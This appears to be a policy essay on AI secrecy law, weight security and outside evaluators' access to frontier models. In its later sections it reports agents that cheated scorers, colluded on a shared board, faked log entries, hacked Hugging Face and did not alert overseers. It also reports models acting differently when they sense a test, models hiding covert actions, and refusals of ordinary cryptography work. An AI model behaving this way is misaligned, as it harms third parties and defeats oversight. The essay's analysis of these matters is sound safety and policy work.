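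Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the ruling isn't binding but still see a "high chance" of liability for a model that assembles nuclear secrets from public sources. They seem too confident, since the theory rests on one judge's preliminary order. A developer that had worked hard to filter its model's answers would also have a decent argument that it lacked the required intent.

The Energy Department's regulations limit classification more than the phrase "born secret" suggests. If a private party generates information without a government contract, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify it, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it may leave out the details. In deciding whether new information is Restricted Data, officials consider whether it is so widely known that classifying it would make the classification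 system less credible, and whether publication would benefit the public. They can't classify it if they have significant doubt about the need. They also can't use the category to withhold information that concerns only public or worker health and safety.

Restricted Data does not expire automatically, but members of the public can propose that the department declassify it. People with access to it are not allowed to comment on suspected Restricted Data in public sources, even to say whether it is accurate. So if someone posts a chatbot's bomb design online, cleared weapons experts who can tell whether it would work cannot legally share that judgment publicly.

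Some people want a similar law for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treated the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, including research outside government. But they concluded that Congress would have to pass new legislation, and that using such a law to stop publication would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

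Mark and Scher thought that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They relied partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged export restrictions on his encryption software in the 1990s. The courts' reasoning treated source code, which people can read, more favorably than machine-readable code, though the case set no binding precedent. A commentary in Lawfare similarly argues that weights work only as instructions to a machine. If this is right, the government would find it easier to stop a developer from releasing weights than an evaluator from publishing a written report, which is better for outside scrutiny than the reverse.

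### Patent applications and foreign nationals

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only once an inventor files for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. An inventor who obeys can seek compensation, but one who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

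The Act probably matters little for safety findings. A test result or a list of a model's dangerous abilities isn't an invention, so an order would affect it only if it appeared in a patent application. A separate piece in Lawfare explains that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection available to developers, and companies don't file trade secrets with the Patent Office. The most likely target of an order is a new training method that someone tries to patent.

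Export rules are a more practical obstacle, because many AI researchers are foreign. Under Commerce Department regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. This "deemed export" may require a license, depending on the technology and the country. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt. The rules generally don't cover published information or fundamental research intended for publication, so the restriction ends once someone lawfully publishes the material.

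Under this exemption, a developer may be free to publish a technical detail yet need a license to show it in confidence to a Chinese researcher auditing its model. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, describes the same pattern in a January 2025 Commerce Department rule on the weights of advanced models. The rule exempted published weights because the department judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. Four months later, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

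A model's answers can raise the same problem when a user asks for controlled technical data. If a user in China obtains such data from an American model, the exporter is most plausibly the company that built the model and gave the user access, according to an analysis in Just Security. A developer could therefore break export rules if a foreign safety tester, while testing for dangerous answers, got controlled data out of its model. Blocking foreign internet addresses isn't always enough to solve the problem. A specialist quoted in ClearanceJobs' *AI Developer Anthropic Disabled Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Platforms* (2026) noted that it can't satisfy a rule based on nationality, such as the federal directive to Anthropic that June.

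### One model in three forms

An example shows how these rules apply together. A company trains a model at its own expense and sells it to the public. It then fine-tunes a second version for the Air Force on classified mission records. A federal agency tests both versions in a secure facility and writes a report. The agency marks the hacking results Secret and treats the rest of the report as controlled unclassified information.

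Three people without security clearances ask to see all this: an American auditor who has a nondisclosure agreement with the company, a German citizen who is an academic at a German university, and an official from a California regulator.

| | American auditor | German academic | California official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model and the company's own tests of it | Whatever the company agrees to share, including weights | The public product and published results; the company may need an export license to share unpublished technology | Whatever the company volunteers, plus what state law makes it file |
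| Version tuned on classified data | No access to the model; only facts that the agency has released | The same, and foreign citizens cannot normally get a clearance | The same, unless a federal agency grants a clearance and finds a need to know |
| Secret pages of the agency's report | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Controlled unclassified pages of the report | Only what the agency decides to share for a lawful government purpose | The same, and the agency may exclude foreigners | The best chance of the three, since work with state governments can serve such a purpose |

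The Secret pages include results on the commercial model, but this doesn't make the model secret. The auditor hasn't seen the report and isn't working for the government, so she can test the model for the same hacking ability and publish what she finds, as long as her agreement with the company allows it. If the agency hired her to run the same test, an official could classify her results because they would be information produced for the government.

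The Air Force version is much harder to check. The company can show the auditor the model it started from, but not how the extra training changed the model's refusals. As a substitute, it could tune a copy of the commercial model on similar but harmless documents and let her study the effect on the safeguards. If the company does this independently and uses nothing from the classified work, Executive Order 13526 gives officials no basis for classifying the results. The defense disclosure clause might still apply, because the experiment arguably pertains to a program related to the contract, so the company would be wise to get written approval first.

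### What the law compels and what companies choose

Classification bars all three people from seeing the Air Force version and the Secret pages. It doesn't restrict the auditor's access to the commercial model's weights, its training data or the company's internal test results. If she can't see those, it is usually because the company has decided not to show her. Trade secret law lets a company withhold them and gives it a reason to be careful about sharing them, because a secret shared too freely loses protection. A nondisclosure agreement like the auditor's reduces that risk.

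A company that sells to the Pentagon has another reason to be discreet. Defense officials can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems as a supply chain risk, as they tried to do with Anthropic, and the Department of War's rules let them withhold their reasons. If they do, the company can't contest the exclusion in a bid protest. Officials must first obtain a risk assessment, find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. Even so, a developer that depends on defense revenue might prefer not to publish a result that embarrasses its customer. If it cited confidentiality, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it meant a legal duty or its own commercial interest.

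The most useful question to ask a company that withholds model information is whose permission it would need to release it. If it would need an agency's permission, it can usually name the rule that applies without revealing the secret, unless the contract's existence is classified. If it could release the information without anyone's permission, it is choosing to withhold it, even if its press office mentions national security.

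The defense disclosure clause combines legal compulsion with company choice, since the developer agreed to it and the contracting officer can approve any release of unclassified information. If the officer refuses a request, the Pentagon is responsible for the company's silence. But a developer that has never submitted a request can't fairly blame the Pentagon, because the clause requires only ten business days' notice.

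## What secrecy protects and how much security it adds

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy depends on releases causing harm, and the rules on who must approve a release don't show whether it would. The harm is clear for model weights but much less clear for test scores or safety procedures. American developers have also suffered several losses that no secrecy law would have prevented.

### Ranking information by the harm it could do

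The table runs from the most dangerous information to the least.

| Information | Who could use it, and for what | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A state or a well-funded criminal group, to run the model without its safeguards | Until newer models overtake it; nobody can recall a copy |
| Working exploits | Any competent hacker, to break into systems that have the flaw | Until owners repair those systems, which takes days for a phone and sometimes years for industrial equipment |
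| Training methods | A rival developer with enough computing power, to build a comparable model | Until rivals work them out or find something better |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Any user, to get answers that the model should refuse | Until the developer fixes them, though similar tricks may work on later models |
| Test questions | A developer, to train a model to pass; an attacker, if the questions contain dangerous details | Until testers write new ones |
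| Test scores | An attacker choosing a model; a rival measuring its own progress | Until the next release |
| Incident reports | An attacker who wants to repeat the incident | Until the developer fixes the cause |
| Safety procedures | An insider or thief looking for gaps in a particular check | While the procedure stays in force |

People could reasonably swap neighboring rows, but a RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues offers some support for the broad order. They rated read access to a model's internals high for theft, and access to training data high for rebuilding a similar model. They rated access to evaluation data and results medium for defeating safeguards and low for causing direct harm. These ratings cover how much each kind of access would help an attacker, but not the damage that would follow.

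One document often contains several kinds of information. If CAISI reports that a model broke into a water utility's pump controller, the report contains a score (the model succeeded), a test question (the make of controller) and an exploit (the commands the model used). Only the exploit lets a reader repeat the attack. The score shows criminals that the model is worth trying, which does real harm if they can already buy access to it but little if the developer hasn't released it. It is harder to decide whether to keep the make of controller secret, because publishing it would help attackers find the weakness and help utilities fix it.

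Officials classify information for ten years by default, but few of the items in the table justify secrecy for that long. Ten years might be justified for an exploit for equipment that nobody can easily replace, but not for a test score for a model that the developer will retire next year.

### What thieves and copiers have taken

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, gave developers a common scale for protecting weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 ways to steal them and sets out five security levels, according to the attacker that each should stop:

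- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by leading state hackers
- Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states

Most of the measures RAND recommended involve engineering or staff management, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them and hiring teams to attack the developer's defenses. A company can do all this without the government classifying anything. But RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach Level 5, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies can't hold off a determined state alone.

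Much of that work was unfinished two years later. In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was still urging federal agencies to speed up technical standards for high-security data centers, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*.

The failures that became public in 2026 were much simpler than anything at RAND's upper levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three at Anthropic. In March, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic intended, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began its limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the model. The group could use the model, which is much less serious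 than having its weights, but it had bypassed a restriction Anthropic imposed for safety reasons.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which doesn't require a break-in. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper models. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They also alleged that the companies spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, CyberScoop reported. *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's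 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (SecureWorld, 2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

The accusation comes from one side of a rivalry, but it fits earlier reports. Just Security traces them to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. How much the copiers gained is less certain. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, thinks distillation partly explains the rapid progress of Chinese models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in April that the distilled models' abilities might not hold up as detection improves.

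Classification would not have prevented this copying, because the developers were selling their models' answers to anyone with an account. The government could have stopped it only by keeping the models off the open market. The practical defenses are checks on who opens an account and software that detects coordinated requests. Openness probably helped here. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies published which American models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests, so other developers could look for the same signs.

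Secrecy rules could help more against insiders. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors later alleged that he took information about the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains its models. A background investigation might have raised concerns about such an employee, and a strict need-to-know rule could have limited what he saw. But a company can screen its staff and restrict access to its files on its own, and stealing trade secrets is already a crime. Clearances don't guarantee security either, since Edward Snowden held one when he copied NSA files in 2013.

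None of these cases involves a foreign intelligence service breaking in and copying a frontier model's weights, which is the kind of theft RAND's top two security levels are meant to prevent. Such a theft may not have happened yet, or the victims may not know about it. Either way, officials can help developers defend their computers, and can classify what they know about foreign hackers, without making the developers' safety findings secret.

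### Evaluators as a route for attackers

Every outsider with access to a model gives attackers another person to trick or bribe, and often another computer to break into. Hurel and colleagues studied this risk through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consultations with individual experts. In all, 39 experts took part, including people from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The study leaves out open models and testing by government regulators.

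The researchers sorted the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after a test ends. They found that even ordinary question-and-answer access carried some risk, since an attacker can use it for distillation. The ability to change a model's weights or safety controls carried the most risk. Stolen credentials and access left open made the other attacks easier, whatever the evaluator was testing.

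The closest real example came in February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, an AI model it was developing. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to get them back. The case is a strong argument against sending evaluators the weights, but a weaker one against letting them examine a model on the developer's own computers. Most of the other examples don't involve safety evaluators; in one, hackers stole login tokens from a sales chatbot. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are only indicative, so the study identifies ways evaluators could cause a leak but doesn't show how often they do.

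The main gap it identified was the lack of a shared standard. Developers decide case by case what access to give, and their security expectations vary. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. There is also no comprehensive system for publicly reporting incidents in which people misuse or exploit models, so developers and evaluators have little evidence about which precautions work. Developers respond by restricting access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for a proper assessment.

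The remedies are mostly ordinary security practice. Developers would limit access to what the test requires, review records of evaluators' sessions and set credentials to expire automatically. Evaluators would have to pass a security assessment before starting, report any breaches and destroy sensitive data afterward. The study also recommends secure computing environments that prevent evaluators from exporting the weights. Clearance appears only once in its list of controls, as one possible basis for giving some evaluators more access than others.

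The first recommendation in Hurel and colleagues' summary of their study is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Google supported the study, so a reader might have expected it to favor keeping outsiders away.

### Two cryptographic disclosures

In late 2026, AI companies made two opposite decisions within a week about how much to reveal about mathematical weaknesses their researchers had found in cryptography, the methods that keep online data private.

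Anthropic had published such work before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. A theoretical result that only makes an attack faster is harder to check. A proof in Lean, a language whose software checks each logical step, can help, but human experts still have to check that the theorem matches the claim people care about.

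Anthropic's November findings were mostly theoretical. They concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and underlies several of the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. On November 16 the company shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. On November 30 it published the papers with machine-checked proofs, and the panel released its own assessment the same day.

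The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on certain lattices with a regular structure. These lattices consist of components, each of size *n*. If the number of components stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. However, the US standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security, and the attack scales badly with the number of components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to carry it out against the weakest versions of the standards.

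Publication let outsiders check the proofs, estimate the cost themselves and look for improvements, which the panel thought likely. CIRG had used AI models to make the attack more efficient before estimating its cost, so it wasn't relying only on Anthropic's reassurance. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the strongest settings they could support and combine schemes that depend on different mathematics.

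The open disclosure did not verify Anthropic's statement to the panel that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. A proof can confirm an attack that someone found, but it can't show how hard they looked for others. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

The other disclosure began on December 2, when the NSA (2026) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it didn't identify the companies, the systems or the methods.

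The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels from the NCSC's American partner. Whitehouse wouldn't name the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

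On December 5 the companies identified themselves as Anthropic and OpenAI. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, but that the new US post-quantum standards didn't share them. The companies had consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

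Outsiders could tell from this that two competitors and two governments agreed a serious weakness existed. That is decent evidence, and Britain's confirmation makes it less likely that the claim was invented or badly mistaken. But Whitehouse didn't explain how his agency had checked the mathematics, and the companies named no independent cryptographer who had seen it. Outsiders couldn't judge whether "no immediate threat" was right or estimate what resources an attack would take. Network operators could follow the general advice to move to post-quantum cryptography, but couldn't tell which of their older systems to replace first.

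The partial disclosures also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that mixed messages had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, while Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose. Secrecy wasn't the only cause. Rumors that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption, had begun before the NSA's notice, and the lattice papers came out two days before it.

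There was a reasonable case for each choice. Publishing an impractical attack on lattices gave criminals almost nothing, while publishing a working attack on cryptography already in use could expose people who hadn't had time to change systems. Knodel (2026) argued in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But a delay needn't exclude independent experts. Anthropic's two weeks of private review let cryptographers prepare an assessment before the lattice papers became public. The companies could have arranged a similar review of the withheld findings and then named the reviewers, even if their report had to stay private.

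The greater danger may be that restrictions spread from the attack itself to research in general. Grubbs (2026), an academic cryptographer, wrote in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that AI models had begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic cryptography, including tasks the same models would have done weeks earlier. He also cited a Financial Times report that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their cryptographic investigations and leave further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Grubbs accepted the safety concerns as legitimate but feared that the restrictions could cripple independent research. If they do, fewer outsiders will be able to find the next weakness or notice that an official assessment is wrong.

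### How much a few months are worth

Secrecy about a closed model loses much of its value if anyone can download a model of similar ability a few months later. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and search for the same software flaws. Federal review of covered models excludes open-weight models, so officials could keep a closed model's test result classified Secret while the capability it describes becomes, in effect, available to everyone. This weakens the case for hiding test scores and general descriptions of what a model can do more than the case for protecting the newest model's weights, since a thief who steals those weights doesn't have to wait for open models to catch up.

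Defenders of secrecy reply that a few months can make a large difference. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on places such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Two months earlier, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had made a similar prediction in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*: "The timeline is not years, it is months." These are forecasts, and some of the companies sell the defenses they recommend. Still, a short delay does the public little harm if security teams use it to fix a flaw that attackers would otherwise exploit at once.

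Whether six months of secrecy is long enough depends on how long the repair takes. A company that runs a website can often install a software fix within days, but replacing cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, but the NSA warned that some devices may need new hardware. The agency also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Keeping a weakness secret for six months does not protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already stored if that service later finds the weakness itself.

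The people who repair vulnerable systems also have to know about the flaws. A water utility with no staff holding security clearances would still have the same vulnerable pump controllers after a six-month delay, unless officials told it which ones to disconnect or replace.

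## What outside reviewers find and what they need to see

Londoño argues that hidden mistakes last longer, which is a good reason to give up some secrecy only if outsiders do catch mistakes. Nobody can check whether they do for federal agencies, because the results of the agencies' classified tests stay inside the government. There is more evidence for developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI both let small outside teams read internal material in 2026.

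### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a long section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the risk that a model could act on aims its makers never intended while doing important work. Anthropic based its case for low risk on eight claims. One was that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Others were that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it hadn't.

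The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report leaves out some of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the internal version for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked from that one document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

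The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk as of July was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. The verdict is therefore less comforting than it sounds, since every developer is trying to make its models more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

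The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These made them think that Anthropic's monitoring, the automated checks it runs on what its models do inside the company, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they could show an insider or a model what the checks miss. But anyone who relied on the public version would have overestimated a safeguard that will matter more as the models improve.

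This is the best evidence in the dispute for letting reviewers see more than a published summary. Someone with only the summary can test whether the argument is consistent, but can't tell whether the company chose typical examples. The reviewers needed only a fuller copy of one report, not the model's weights. The public still has to rely on METR's account of what the examples showed.

When METR reviewed the same report's section on the risk that AI will automate AI research, Anthropic gave it much more information, providing extensive internal data as well as the private text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't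 adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and said it expected the company to revise the public text.

None of these reviews uncovered a hidden catastrophe, and METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low. But METR found that Anthropic's reasons for this conclusion were weak, even though the conclusion was probably correct. That is still useful to know, because a company that relies on weak reasons may not notice when its conclusion is no longer true.

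Outside review can also help before the reviewers have read anything. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling material to share with METR found transcripts that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have found the fourth case eventually without preparing for outside review, but it had already finished the search meant to catch such cases.

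### The Hugging Face investigation

In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) try to break into practice software using a specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store.

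For weeks the public learned more about the hack from Hugging Face, its victim, than from OpenAI. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's short update. That same day, July 29, OpenAI agreed to let in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

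They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they had to work with:

- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts)
- a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
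- free use of OpenAI's models to analyze all this, worth roughly $400,000

METR took no other payment. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking more for information about how the automated scorer worked than for the answers to their tasks. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another, though all the ones investigators found were small tests. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace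 investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the outside team with details about how the agents communicated that OpenAI had not already presented. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26, and drew on the outside team's work to write it, so nobody can cleanly separate the two contributions.

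OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most damaging information. Its report acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside team couldn't have judged this because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The scope also excluded the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. Even honest, independent investigators can miss the most important failure if the company decides which questions they may ask.

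The investigators' understanding improved as OpenAI gave them more transcripts. On the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Until the third visit, the team thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of some project. They then learned that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated the work of hundreds of others. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they might have published a much poorer account of who was organizing the cheating.

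The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. A reviewer who has to use the developer's model to analyze evidence is less independent than one with adequate tools of its own.

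METR also admitted considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The relationship evidently survived, since Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October the group found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

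### Three levels of access

"Access" meant quite different things in these cases. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper combines the first two into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches these to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

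Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive). The table shows how the paper's reasoning applies to both errors.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Errors it helps to rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers, sometimes its chain of thought, and minimal information | Missing a danger that the right questions would reveal | The model can do more than the questions brought out |
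| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each word, and substantial information | Mistaking chance for a real result; repeating the developer's blind spots | The ability appears only after further training |
| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal computations, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | Missing abilities that the model has but doesn't show in its answers | Nobody thought to test for the danger |

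Charnock and colleagues would use AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest advances or when the decision to release depends on the result. Outsiders who get no access before release are worse off than at any of these levels, because they can test only the commercial product, with its safeguards on, and by then any harm may have started.

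More time reduces both kinds of error because evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix broken tests and check whether surprising results recur. A false alarm can be expensive for a developer, so companies have their own reason to allow a second week.

Reviews don't always combine model access with detailed information about the model. METR's October reviewers had a great deal of information about Anthropic's models but used no model access. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an ordinary interface, with only a little additional information from Anthropic. The model did so well that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. More access alone wouldn't have fixed this, because METR also needed harder tasks.

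### Models that notice the test

All these methods become less reliable if a model has "evaluation awareness", meaning that it can tell a test from real use and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued in May 2026 that evaluators should now assume models can tell the difference. A deceptive model with this ability could pass every test and misbehave after release.

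An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought will sometimes see the model write that it is probably being tested. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and found that it took fewer covert actions (rule-breaking that the model hides) when it thought it was being tested. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

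A model can also recognize a test without writing this down. Anthropic looked for signs of it in the internal computations of Mythos Preview and found unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, against 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. On those figures, an evaluator who reads only the reasoning would miss most of the problem. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have:

- the raw chain of thought
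- versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train it further
- the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer
- any tool the developer uses internally to suppress the model's sense that it is in a test

It also asks that outside evaluators get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

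Apollo earns its income from such evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but its figures support much of the case, though they support some requests better than others. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is more than ordinary users get but much less than full access to its internals. The case for access to activations rests mainly on work that Anthropic did itself. That work shows that studying activations can reveal something that reading the reasoning misses, but not that an outside team would have found more than Anthropic did. Outsiders could at least have checked whether the 6.5% figure was right.

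Newer evidence makes Apollo's concern more pressing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows. The institute also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so evaluators with white-box access would be using immature tools.

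### Limits that have nothing to do with defense

Evaluators typically get only days to test a new model. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The usual reasons are the release schedule and the staff time it takes to support outsiders.

Limits on how fast a user can send requests also restrict what evaluators can do. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators began with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, but a single transcript could run to many millions. OpenAI eventually raised the limit to 400 million. It also had to turn off filters that were blocking the team's questions about hacking. Without such cooperation, an evaluator may not be able to run enough tests to tell a real effect from chance.

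Trade secrets account for most of the redactions METR described in that report. The team's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version, and the team had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Both competitors and outsiders trying to work out why the model behaved as it did would want those details.

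Contract terms vary more than the phrase "independent review" suggests. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review. In November, Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. The second arrangement is much better for readers because they can at least tell when something is missing.

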